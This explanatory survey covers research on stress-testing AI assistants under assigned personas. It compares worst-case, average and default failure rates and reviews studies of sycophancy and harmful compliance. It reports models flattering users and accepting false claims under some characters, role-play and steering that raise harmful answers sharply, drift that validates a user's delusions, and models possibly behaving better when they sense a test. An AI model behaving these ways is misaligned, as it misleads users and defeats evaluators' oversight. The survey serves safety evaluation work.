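# Stress-testing AI assistants under their most vulnerable personas

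## What a persona configuration is and what a worst-case test measures

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. Its developer has trained it to answer as one particular character, who is helpful, courteous and unwilling to assist with serious harm. The same model can play other characters. Companies use this to build companions, tutors and customer-service agents, and users assign characters of their own. Under some characters, a model flatters more, accepts more false claims, or carries out requests it would otherwise refuse. In a worst-case persona test, testers look for such characters, ideally before release, and report how the model behaves under the worst one they find.

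### The default assistant and how to replace it

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. People wrote most of that text and much of it is about people, so predicting it well takes some grasp of how different characters talk and what they want. In post-training, the developer uses sample conversations and ratings of the model's answers to adjust the model until it reliably responds as a single character, the default assistant, which is the one users meet when nobody has assigned a persona.

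In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) take the talk of characters quite literally. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training selects one of them and refines it. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains, but it fits an early example they recount. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues got a model to act as a rudimentary assistant by placing fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question.

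Developers now deliberately shape an assistant's personality during post-training, which Lambert (2026) calls character training in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Anthropic first used it on its Claude 3 models, and Lambert notes that little had been published about it by mid-2026. Outsiders can therefore test how a default assistant behaves but know little about how training produced that behavior.

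The default persona is also less fixed than the word "default" suggests. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the default assistant with 275 other roles inside three open models (ones whose weights anyone can download) and concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default. Conversations with emotionally distressed users, or about the model's own workings, caused persona drift, meaning that the models moved away from the default although nobody had asked for a different character.

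Someone who wants a different character on purpose has four ways to get it:

- With a system prompt, the developer describes the character in instructions that the model reads before the conversation starts.
- With example dialogues, the developer adds sample exchanges in which the character speaks, and the model continues in the same manner.
- With fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on text in the character's voice, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour.
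- With activation steering, the developer adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while writing, having extracted that direction by comparing responses that show a trait with responses that lack it.

A persona configuration is a character together with the method used to produce it. The definition includes the method because the method can change the result. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same personality profiles through system prompts, example dialogues and steering. On one model, a profile that was among the safest under prompting became the most dangerous under steering. The methods also differ in who can use them. Any user can paste a character description into a chat window, but steering requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

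In this literature, "persona" can also refer to the user. The survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, where it belongs to the user. A user profile is information about the user, for instance that she is a retired nurse who distrusts her doctor. An assistant can keep its default character and still treat her differently because of that information. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) collected two weeks of interaction context from 38 users and found that profiles stored in the model's memory were associated with the largest increases in overly affirmative answers, 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A test that varies only the assistant's character would miss this effect.

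### Sycophancy, agreeableness and compliance

Sycophancy means agreeing with or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests call for correction. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that confirms London when a user asks for the capital of France and adds that it is probably London. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) sets a stricter condition, that the model must echo a false claim that contradicts the answer it would otherwise have given, which excludes errors due to ignorance. It treats praise as a separate behaviour, since a model can praise a user excessively even when the user is right.

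Other cases are less clear. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites earlier work in which experts consistently recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagreed about many other candidate behaviours. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues against treating all agreement as a fault, because politeness and cooperative conversation can look like sycophancy while doing no harm.

Agreeableness is a personality trait, and a character can be very agreeable without failing at anything. It is one of the Big Five traits that psychologists commonly use to describe personality, along with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). An agreeable character, such as a mediator who looks for the compromise in every quarrel, trusts people, cooperates, sympathises and avoids conflict. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026)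 measures the trait by having a model rate, from 1 to 5, how accurately each of 40 questionnaire statements describes a character. Li and colleagues use the Big Five to construct personas. Their simplest personas set one trait high or low and hold the other four at a moderate level.

Questionnaire scores of this sort are rough, so "high agreeableness" is a usable but imprecise label for a persona. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, found that larger models score as more agreeable in their assistant persona, but also that reordering the questions could shift the results a good deal. Even large models, with more than 400 billion parameters, showed standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

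Compliance means carrying out a request, here mainly one that the default assistant would refuse. For example, a compliant assistant names a seller when a user asks where to buy steroids. Testers measure compliance with two rates. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model openly declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests whose responses a judge, usually another model, rates as harmful. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing useful.

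These behaviors often do not change together, so a model playing a character who hates conflict may flatter users freely and still refuse harmful requests. Lambert reproduces answers to the steroid question from a small Llama model (Llama is Meta's family of open models) that researchers had fine-tuned into five personalities, including a caring one and a casual one. The tone varies a great deal, but all five decline. Ibrahim and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They fine-tuned five models on warmer versions of ordinary answers, and when users stated a false belief, the warm models made errors 11 percentage points more often than the originals. Yet the warm and original models refused a standard set of harmful requests at similar rates.

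I would not lean on that separation too hard, though, and neither do the data.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained four small open models on answers rewritten to be warmer, and two of them became easier to jailbreak, or trick into complying with harmful requests. One of the four had complied with 94% of the harmful instructions before this training, so it had little room to get worse. A tester has to measure sycophancy and harmful compliance separately, and the worst persona for one may not be the worst for the other.

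Research on sycophancy began with the default assistant. Developers had come to rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the kind of answer people prefer when they compare its outputs. According to Shah and colleagues, Ethan Perez and colleagues first characterised the resulting sycophancy systematically in 2022. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five leading assistants and attributed it to the human judgments, which favoured agreeable answers. Neither study varied the persona, and developers have long since replaced the assistants tested.

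### Default, average and worst case

Bringing the persona in takes a little notation. Let S(m,p) be the failure rate of model m under persona p: the share of test prompts on which the model fails, given a definition of failure that the tester fixes beforehand. For sycophancy, failure might mean confirming a false claim; for compliance, giving a harmful answer. Write p0 for the default assistant and p1 to pn for the personas that the tester tries. Then:

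default rate = S(m,p0)

average rate = [S(m,p1) + ... + S(m,pn)] / n

worst-case rate = the largest of S(m,p0), S(m,p1), ..., S(m,pn)

Suppose a model fails on 5% of prompts by default and under nine of ten personas, and on 50% under the tenth. The average over the ten personas is (9 × 5% + 50%) / 10 = 9.5%, which matches none of the individual rates. A second model that fails on 9.5% of prompts under every persona has the same average, but its worst case is 9.5% rather than 50%. The average also falls as the tester adds personas with low failure rates. With ninety-nine personas at 5% and one at 50%, the average is 5.45%, while the maximum is still 50%.

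Measured gaps can be wider than this. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, looked cautious without a persona, giving unsafe responses to 3.3% of the harmful requests in Li and colleagues' tests. The rate averaged 17.3% across the personas they set by system prompt and reached 81.8% under the worst persona, which they set by steering.

The worst-case formula includes p0 because the default is sometimes the most vulnerable. Shah and colleagues scored sycophancy on opinion questions, counting partial agreement as half a failure. The same Llama model scored 36% as a generic assistant and averaged 5% over 275 personas. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model from Google, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 37% as a generic assistant and averaging 59% over the personas. Studies also differ in what they use as a baseline. Shah and colleagues compare personas with a generic assistant, whereas Li and colleagues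 compare them with a persona that has all five traits at a moderate level, which is already an assigned character.

A maximum covers only the personas tested. Adding more can raise it but not lower it, so, sampling error aside, the reported figure is a lower bound on the true worst case. Two developers who tested different sets of personas have not measured the same thing. S is also an average over prompts within each persona. If a test covers eight topics of equal size and every failure is in medicine, a failure rate of 5% overall means 40% in medicine. A single score also doesn't show the kind of failure. *Gotta Catch them all* gives the example of two models with equal sycophancy scores, one seeking approval and the other avoiding conflict, which may need different fixes.

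The worst-case rate from a stress test measures how bad a model's behaviour can get. Estimating how often it will get that bad requires a forecast that weights each persona by how much people use it. Suppose the persona with the 50% failure rate appears in one conversation in a thousand, and the model fails 5% of the time in the rest. The forecast is then about 5.05%, barely above the default, while the worst-case rate is still 50%. But those conversations may not be spread evenly across the public. If a company has built a companion app on that persona, its customers face the 50% rate every time they use it.

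## Three views on testing the worst persona before release

A developer with limited time before a release could look for a persona that fails half the time but appears in only one conversation in a thousand, study the other 999 conversations, or train the model to leave its default character less easily. Between December 2025 and November 2026, researchers argued for each option. They disagree about which should come first, but none of those named below rejects worst-case testing outright, and some who would put their effort elsewhere call adversarial tests essential.

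### Stress-test the personas first

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Floor*, make the most direct case for testing personas before deployment. They work at Amazon's cloud business and the bank HSBC, and they write from the perspective of companies that build on a model. Zhang and colleagues think these companies underrate the risk of adding a few lines that tell the assistant to be enthusiastic or thorough. They ask how much customisation a model can take before it starts agreeing with users' false claims. They want companies to measure a model's "alignment floor", the minimum alignment it keeps under any persona, before deploying a customised assistant.

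Zhang and colleagues argue in part that nobody can spot the risky persona by reading its description. In their test, an agreeable persona did less damage than an outgoing one, and the effects on one model did not predict the effects on the other. If that holds generally, a company cannot rely on someone else's list of safe personas. They also expect the problem to grow as companies switch to smaller, cheaper models. They think these models resist false claims less well, and such models often run the products with custom personas.

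Their measure applies the earlier S(m,p) to sycophancy:

floor range = largest S(m,p) − smallest S(m,p)

They call a model safe to customise if the range is below 10 percentage points, but the range doesn't measure the worst-case rate. A model that is sycophantic 60% of the time under every persona has a range of zero and passes. A model can also fail because one persona makes it much less sycophantic than usual. This happened in their own data, where a sceptical character accounts for more than half of the range they report for the weaker model. A company that adopts the range would also need the worst-case rate.

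Zhang and colleagues like the measure partly because a compliance team can audit it. They suggest guaranteeing that a model stays at least 85% truthful under every persona tested. The stronger of their two models falls short, at 80% under an anxious persona, but with twenty questions per persona the difference is one answer. The guarantee would also cover only sycophancy, which they treat as a stand-in for wider failures. They leave open whether the minimum extends to harmful requests.

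Medical researchers want similar tests for clinical models. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge*, a study from May 2026, nine user personas challenged a model's correct treatment advice. How often the model gave way depended heavily on the persona. Vulnerable personas swayed it more than authority figures did, which the researchers had not expected. They concluded that pre-deployment assessment should include persona-driven sycophancy tests. The study supports varying the user profile, but it did not test the assistant's own character.

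*SycoEval-EM* (2026), which simulates emergency-care encounters, recommends adversarial testing over several turns before anyone certifies a clinical model, because fixed benchmarks are poor predictors of how well a model resists social pressure. All the persuasion tactics in the study worked about equally well, so a tester in that setting would gain little by searching for the worst one but would still need to apply pressure.

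Li and colleagues want testers to check each model with both prompting and steering, since the two methods can rank the same persona very differently. They also warn against relying on a model's ability to reason before it answers, because the reasoning models they tested still complied with some harmful requests. To get a clear signal, they set personality traits to extremes and used only single-turn exchanges, leaving milder characters and longer conversations for later work. Readers who doubt that tests of extreme personas reveal much about real products will object to that choice.

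### Start from what the product will meet

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) gives the fullest case for starting with ordinary use. OpenAI separates two purposes that developers have tended to mix in release tests. One is to learn how a model behaves in situations that will almost never arise, and the other is to learn which failures will occur in use and how often. OpenAI still considers stress tests crucial for rare situations, but a poor guide to frequency because testers choose the prompts with particular failures in mind.

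OpenAI estimates how often an unreleased model will fail by replaying real conversations. It takes recent exchanges with an existing model, deletes the last answer, has the unreleased model write a new one, and counts the failures. After release, it can compare the forecast with the failure rate in real traffic. A worst-case figure can't be checked this way, because a low failure rate in ordinary use would not show that the figure was wrong.

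Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most pre-release evaluations cover too little, represent use badly and look like tests to the model. The last problem could affect persona tests in particular. A character that no customer would write might reveal to the model that it is being tested, and the model may then behave better than it would for a customer.

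OpenAI says the method complements adversarial testing but cannot replace it. Very rare failures will not show up in a sample, and past conversations may not match how people use a more capable model. The chat data also came from ChatGPT, so it would not cover personas such as a companion or tutor that another company builds on an OpenAI model with its own system prompt. A new product has no past conversations to replay.

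*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares public red-teaming benchmarks (collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers) with ordinary traffic. The benchmark prompts cluster in a narrow region, far from what people usually type. The paper concludes that they could still be close to what real attackers send, but that nobody can check without a large public collection of attack traffic. It prioritizes building that collection over enlarging the benchmarks.

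In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) focus on users rather than prompts. They define user welfare safety as how safe advice is for a particular person to act on, given their circumstances and vulnerabilities. For example, debt advice that suits someone with savings may ruin someone without any. In their study, a model acting as judge rated the same answers as less safe once it had a highly vulnerable user's profile. An assistant can fail in this way while in its default character, polite and factually correct, so a search for bad personas would not find the problem.

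Their other result complicates OpenAI's approach as well as persona testing. Adding the personal details that people say they would disclose did not close the gap between the judge's scores with and without the full profile. So a tester who replays real conversations still lacks some of the information needed to tell whether an answer is dangerous. Kempermann and colleagues consider adversarial evaluations an essential foundation but not enough alone, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to run profile-based tests at scale.

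Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, question the use of persona prompts to test for sycophancy. Researchers often describe an invented user to a model and count the model as sycophantic if its answers shift towards that user. Batzner and colleagues ask whom these invented users represent, and whether the method mistakes personalisation for sycophancy. A model that gives a doctoral student a more technical answer has adapted to the student but has not necessarily flattered them. Batzner and colleagues grant that persona prompts let a researcher vary one attribute at a time.

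They also found that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Without that measurement, they would prefer that researchers use a plainer term such as "response alignment". Their doubts are mostly about descriptions of users, but their doubt about representativeness applies equally to the characters that testers assign to an assistant.

### Anchor the default character

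Lu and colleagues argued for anchoring in January 2026. They saw persona drift in conversations that a tester working down a list of bad personas would never have started. In one of them, a user believed they were developing a new theory of AI sentience, and the model called the user a pioneer and dismissed their family's worries.

They conclude that a developer needs both to build a good character and to keep the model in it, and that the work of building the character is wasted if the developer neglects to keep the model there. They therefore call for training and steering methods that anchor the model more deeply in its character. They tried one such method, which limits how far a model's activations can move from the default, and it made harmful answers less common.

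Marks and colleagues offer a theory to guide building the character. If post-training selects one character from many, each training example is also evidence of what sort of character gives that answer. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its system prompt confidential. The developer could train the assistant to say that it does not know its instructions or that it cannot share them. Either answer keeps the prompt confidential, but the first is a lie, and Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would favour a character more willing to lie.

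They therefore recommend adding stories of admirable AI systems to the training data. They describe Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character it intends for Claude, as partly an attempt to create such a role model. They also expect traits such as deceptiveness to stay recognisable inside a model, so developers can look for them there as well as in conversation. They do not rule out that something other than the character drives part of an assistant's behaviour. If it does, a well-anchored character will not remove the risk.

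At least one developer, Reflection, already trains its model to keep its identity as an AI assistant in all circumstances. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company treats this identity as an invariant and trained the model, Beam, on ordinary questions about who it is and on attempts to talk it out of that identity. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) goes further by making a safe role the target of safety training. Its method fine-tunes that role into the model's weights to defend against role-play, which attackers often use to get round safety rules.

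Anchoring a model to its default character has drawbacks. Distance from that character is only a rough sign of danger. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A developer that holds its model close to the default may therefore lose harmless characters along with harmful ones, which matters to a company that sells role-play. Identity training doesn't remove the need for testing either, because a model could still introduce itself as Beam while flattering the user, and only a test of its behaviour would reveal that.

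### Where the approaches meet

*Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) combines a search for bad personas with anchoring. Its method trains a model against adversarial personas to give the same answer to a harmful request with a persona as without one. In the earlier notation, this pushes S(m,p) towards S(m,p0). The answer without a persona is the target because mainstream models usually refuse when someone asks directly. Matching makes answers alike but doesn't indicate which ones are good, so the method also trains on preferences between safe and harmful answers, and on examples that keep the model from refusing too much.

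Training a model's other personas to match its default is sensible for harmful requests but not always for sycophancy. The small Llama model that Shah and colleagues tested was more sycophantic as a generic assistant than it was on average under their personas, so training those personas to match the default would have made them more sycophantic on average. A developer therefore needs to test other personas to learn how the default compares before using it as the target.

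Zhang and colleagues propose a form of anchoring that places a sceptical base persona underneath the one the customer sees, so that an enthusiastic shop assistant persona would still question false claims. They expect the base persona to prevail when the two conflict, but they have not tested the combination.

A forecast of failures requires both stress tests and usage data, because it combines the failure rate under each persona with how often people use that persona.

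### Who should test

Much of this depends on access. Only the laboratory, or a company that fine-tunes an open model, can anchor a model's character through training. For a closed model, the laboratory has to run the steering checks that Li and colleagues want or give someone else the access to run them. Laboratories also hold the conversations needed for realistic tests. OpenAI acknowledges that this puts outside auditors at a disadvantage. When it tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as a substitute, its forecasts were rougher but still informative.

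Zhang and colleagues assign the testing to the deploying company. It knows which persona it intends to use, and it can run a sycophancy benchmark with and without that persona through ordinary access to the model. A laboratory cannot anticipate every persona its customers will write. But a company that finds a problem in someone else's closed model can do little except rewrite the prompt or switch models, so the laboratory also needs to see the results. *SycoEval-EM* calls for certification, which suggests an independent tester, since a certificate is more credible when the seller doesn't issue it.

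Outside auditors could already test a model's worst persona with Petri, an open-source set of alignment tests that Anthropic released in October 2025. One model simulates the scenarios, and another scores the transcripts for behaviours such as sycophancy and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others will regard the results as neutral.

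An add-on to the third version runs the tests with a product's real system prompt and surrounding software. An auditor could use it to test the persona that a company ships, if the company shares the prompt. This would partly address the complaint that stress tests are unrealistic, although the user would still be simulated.

### The questions that divide them

How much weight each approach deserves depends largely on six questions of fact.

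- Does an agreeable persona make an assistant more sycophantic? If so, testers know where to look first. Shah and colleagues built their personas to test this link, while Zhang and colleagues found that other traits did more harm.
- How far can a persona weaken refusals of harmful requests? If the effect is small, a safety test of the default assistant tells a developer most of what it needs. A large effect means that such a test can clear a model that is dangerous in another character.
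- Do the weakest personas stay the same across models and methods? A shared list would save everyone work. Li and colleagues found that the ranking of dangerous system-prompt personas largely carried over between models, but not to steering. Zhang and colleagues, who measured sycophancy and task performance, found no carry-over between their two models.
- Do worst-case results predict behaviour in ordinary use? If they do, developers can use stress tests for forecasting as well as for finding rare failures, and the argument over priority loses much of its force.
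- Can testers find the worst persona and measure it reliably? A regulator or customer cannot set a limit on a number that changes with the tester's choice of characters.
- Do current release tests already cover personas? Petri scores the relevant behaviours, but a sycophancy score for the default assistant does not reveal what happens when a customer gives the model another character.

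## Does an agreeable persona make an assistant more sycophantic?

An agreeable persona makes most of the models that researchers have tested more sycophantic, but the effect is usually small, and a few models become less sycophantic. The two studies that address the question most directly seem to disagree. Shah and colleagues found that agreeable characters were more sycophantic than disagreeable ones on nine of 13 models. Zhang and colleagues found that an agreeable persona did less damage than a persona built on any other Big Five trait. The two teams used different kinds of characters, models and questions, which explains much of the disagreement.

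### Opinions put to 275 characters

Shah and colleagues wrote 275 character descriptions of 50 to 150 words, each covering a person's work, temperament and way of talking. One character is a private equity partner who buys failing manufacturers and strips their assets, and another is a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse. Each of 13 open models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, filled in the 40-item questionnaire for every character. These answers, rather than a label in the description, gave the character an agreeableness score from 0 to 1, so the same character could score higher on one model than on another.

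Each model then answered 4,950 prompts as each character, 150 on each of 33 subjects such as diet, immigration and revenge. In each prompt, a user states a debatable opinion, for instance that schools should abolish grades, and invites the model to agree. The model had to begin its answer with one of four set phrases. A script searched for keywords from these phrases and scored agreement as 1, partial agreement or partial disagreement as 0.5, and disagreement as 0, without counting any reasons that followed. A character's sycophancy score is its average over the prompts.

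The table divides the characters at each model's median agreeableness score and gives the average sycophancy of the two groups.

| Model | Correlation of agreeableness with sycophancy | Less agreeable characters | More agreeable characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 0.80 | 1.4% | 5.9% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.68 | 10.5% | 17.2% |
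| LFM2 2.6B | 0.64 | 14.4% | 20.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 24.6% | 32.8% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.42 | 14.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.40 | 29.7% | 34.1% |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.22 | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 61.6% | 56.7% |
| Yi 6B Chat | −0.29 | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The correlation of 0.87 on Llama is very high for this sort of research, and it means that agreeableness accounts for about three quarters of the variation between characters. But two quantities can be closely correlated even when the differences involved are small. The gap between the two groups is widest on Mistral, at 8.2 percentage points. On MiniCPM it is 2.4 points, which is statistically significant only because there are so many characters and prompts.

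The same caution applies to the study's effect sizes, which are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. The abstract gives a largest d of 2.33, even in the version published at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026. The largest value in the paper's results, however, is 1.28, for OLMo, which is the better figure to use. Researchers would normally call 1.28 a large effect, but here it corresponds to a difference of only 5.8 points. The value is large because OLMo's characters barely differ from one another, which makes the spread small.

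Two of the four models without a positive correlation provide little evidence. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with every opinion under every character, so more agreeable characters could not make it more sycophantic. Yi's questionnaire scores hardly distinguished the characters. Its more agreeable group contained 258 of the 275, which can only happen if well over a hundred of them had the same score.

Gemma and GPT-OSS are exceptions. A tester who searched only the agreeable characters on either model would have searched the wrong ones. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, is the largest of the 13, but one model with a gap of 1.5 points is weak evidence that the problem fades with size.

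### How most characters can still beat the default

Llama's agreeable characters were more sycophantic than its disagreeable ones, but nearly all of them were less sycophantic than the model's default. The default scored 36%, while the characters averaged 5%.

These findings are compatible because the correlation compares characters only with each other. The default assistant does not enter into it. The line that Shah and colleagues fitted to the Llama data makes this concrete, with A(p) for the agreeableness of persona p:

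predicted sycophancy = −0.11 + 0.35 × A(p)

For a character with the highest possible agreeableness score, A(p) = 1, the line predicts 24%, which is far above the average character but still 12 points below the default.

Almost any character disagrees with users more than the default assistant does, probably because characters come with opinions, though the study does not establish the reason. An asset-stripping investor has grounds to reject a user's views on wealth and class, while a generic assistant has no position to defend. If this explanation is right, the study partly measures whether a model stays in character. For example, a monk who agrees that people care too much about money is expressing his own view, not flattering the user. Presenting the same character with both an opinion and its opposite would help separate staying in character from sycophancy, since a character who endorses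 both is plainly following the user.

Shah and colleagues combine agreeableness and the comparison with the default in one measure, the Trait-Truthfulness Gap. The averages they report fit this formula:

gap(p) = [S(m,p) − S(m,p0)] × [1 + A(p)]

A typical Llama character has an agreeableness of about 0.46 and a sycophancy score of 5%, so its gap is (0.05 − 0.36) × 1.46 = −0.45, close to the model's reported average of −0.43. A negative gap means the character is less sycophantic than the default. The paper calls a character "truthful" if its gap is below −0.1 and "deceptive" if it is above 0.1. On Llama, 99.3% of characters are truthful. On Gemma, where the default was less sycophantic than most characters, 94.9% are deceptive.

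Those labels are too strong. The prompts are about opinions, so a model can agree without saying anything false, and rejecting 99% of users' opinions does not obviously make it honest. Weighting by agreeableness also makes the more agreeable of two characters look more truthful when both behave identically. For example, two Llama characters who both score 5% get gaps of −0.37 and −0.56 if their agreeableness is 0.2 and 0.8. The plain difference S(m,p) − S(m,p0) is easier to interpret.

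### False claims and seven conditions

Zhang and colleagues tested sycophancy on false factual claims, where agreeing is an error whatever the persona. They used two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's cheaper Nova Lite, under seven conditions: no persona, one persona for each Big Five trait, and a sceptic told to think critically. Each model answered 20 sycophancy questions per condition.

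With no persona, Nova Lite went along with the user on 6 of 20 questions. The agreeable persona raised that to 7, the open-minded one to 9 and the extraverted one to 10, while the sceptical persona lowered it to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed between 3 and 4 throughout.

The agreeable persona changed only one answer on Nova Lite. That is too little to show that agreeableness does harm, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The extraverted persona leads the agreeable one by three answers. The sceptic improved on the no-persona condition by five answers, the largest change of any persona.

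Zhang and colleagues softened their claims when they revised the paper. The April 2026 version, subtitled *When Persona Customization Is Safe*, described Claude Sonnet as "a stable platform on which rich personalization is safe". The revision, subtitled *How Persona Customization Breaks Safety in Weakly-Aligned LLMs*, presents a case study of two models and claims only that at least one strongly aligned model varies little between personas and at least one lightly aligned model varies a lot. This is a sounder reading of the data, because the study has only one model of each sort and the two also differ in size, maker and much else, so it cannot show that stronger alignment training caused the difference.

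### Why the two studies differ

The results conflict most strikingly on whether adding a persona raises or lowers sycophancy. Most characters made Llama less sycophantic than it was without one, while all five Big Five personas made Nova Lite more so. The difference between opinions and facts may explain this. A character's own views give it a reason to reject a user's opinion about grades or immigration, but they don't help with a false claim about chemistry, which the investor and the therapist should answer the same way. Zhang and colleagues also assigned traits through short instructions about manner, such as being enthusiastic, while Shah and colleagues described whole people with jobs and convictions.

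The studies barely overlap on how the traits rank. Shah and colleagues measured only agreeableness, so their agreeable characters may also have been more extraverted, more anxious or kinder, and those differences could have affected the results. Zhang and colleagues tested the traits separately but used only one persona for each, so a different wording of "agreeable" might have changed the ranking.

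An earlier study, *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), tested sycophancy more strictly and got a weaker result. It gave agreeable personas to 12 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model answered a moral dilemma on its own, then saw the dilemma again with a user's conflicting opinion attached. Only a change of answer towards the user's opinion counted as sycophancy, so a model that had held the user's view from the start was not counted as sycophantic.

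On the personality questionnaire, models given the agreeable persona described themselves as much more agreeable under all three wordings of the prompt, but their behaviour hardly changed to match. Giving way to the user was only weakly and inconsistently linked to having the persona, with a clear positive link under some wordings and none under others. Han and colleagues conclude that personas mostly change how a model describes itself.

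That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Llama's correlation of 0.87, but the analysis may hide some of the effect because it estimates one effect across all 12 models for each way of writing the prompt. If agreeableness raises sycophancy on some models and lowers it on others, as in the table above, the effects partly cancel. The study still gives testers good reason not to pick personas by questionnaire scores alone.

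Fine-tuning gives clearer evidence of sycophancy on factual questions. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, and these models made more errors than the originals when users stated a false belief. But warmth is only one part of agreeableness, and training changes a model more deeply than a paragraph in the system prompt does.

### Is engagement the real cause?

Zhang and colleagues have their own explanation for the agreeable persona's mild result. The sceptic was the only persona they had told to resist the user's claims. They suggest that the other personas encouraged the model to engage with those claims, which led it to agree with them. On this account, whether a persona pushes a model towards or against the user's claim matters more than its personality trait.

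The account fits the sceptic well and the other five personas badly. The extraverted persona was assertive, but an assertive character could just as easily contradict the user. The neurotic persona was cautious, nearly the opposite of eagerly engaged, yet it also made Nova Lite more sycophantic. If engagement covers both assertiveness and caution, it means little more than "not told to resist". The account also doesn't explain why extraversion should increase sycophancy more than agreeableness does.

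Steering experiments also suggest that engagement alone does not make a model sycophantic. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), pushing a model's activations towards a sceptic or a judge cut sycophancy substantially, while pushing them towards a peacekeeper or a collaborator barely raised it. A collaborator is about as engaged as a character can be, so if engagement were enough, steering towards that role should have raised sycophancy more.

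The three personas in *Gotta Catch them all* point to a different trait, a willingness to accommodate others, which the study calls flexibility and counts as a facet of agreeableness. All three share this trait, but the warm persona adds dependence on other people, the ingratiating one adds liveliness and insincerity, and the conflict-avoidant one adds anxiety. On Google's Gemma 2, all three corrected users less and accommodated them more. Their answers were so alike that a classifier reading only the text identified the condition correctly just 57.8% of the time.

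A lively character and an anxious one can behave similarly if both are accommodating. This could explain why extraverted and neurotic personas are sycophantic, if the model makes them accommodating even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The study had no lively or anxious persona that wasn't accommodating, so it cannot show that this trait is the cause.

Human ratings also link sycophancy more closely to agreeableness than to extraversion. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people's ratings of a chatbot's sycophancy correlated at 0.47 with how agreeable they found it and 0.27 with how extraverted. For uncritical agreement, the part of the scale closest to what Shah and Zhang measured, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.19. These ratings are impressions, and people may call a chatbot agreeable because they have just watched it give in. But they make it harder to believe that extraversion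 is generally the worse trait for sycophancy.

### Newer models

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) comes closest to testing an agreeable persona on a recent commercial model. Naveed and Fain used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, three personas, which they compared with the model's default. The "objective" persona put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. The "soft" persona looked for what was reasonable in the user's view and disagreed only gently, though it could still point out mistakes. The "hard" persona agreed with the user even when that meant contradicting the facts.

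| Measure | Objective | Default | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions, no pressure | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy after a user repeatedly pushes a wrong answer | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Accepts the user's assumptions without question | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Clears both sides of the same conflict of blame | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
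| Gives warmer feedback when the user likes the work | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |

The soft persona is the informative one because it matched the default's accuracy without pressure but was right 15 points less often under pressure. The character therefore did not make the model less knowledgeable. The test that presents both sides of a conflict also avoids the problem with Shah and colleagues' opinions, because a character with firm views should not find both parties blameless. The soft persona did so in 41% of the conflicts, compared with 25% for the default.

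This result is arguably built in, because Naveed and Fain told the soft persona to validate the user, which is close to telling it to be sycophantic. Shah and colleagues' therapist had no such instruction. This limits what Naveed and Fain's study can show about agreeableness as a trait. It matters less to a company, because real system prompts for companions and customer-service agents often contain this sort of instruction.

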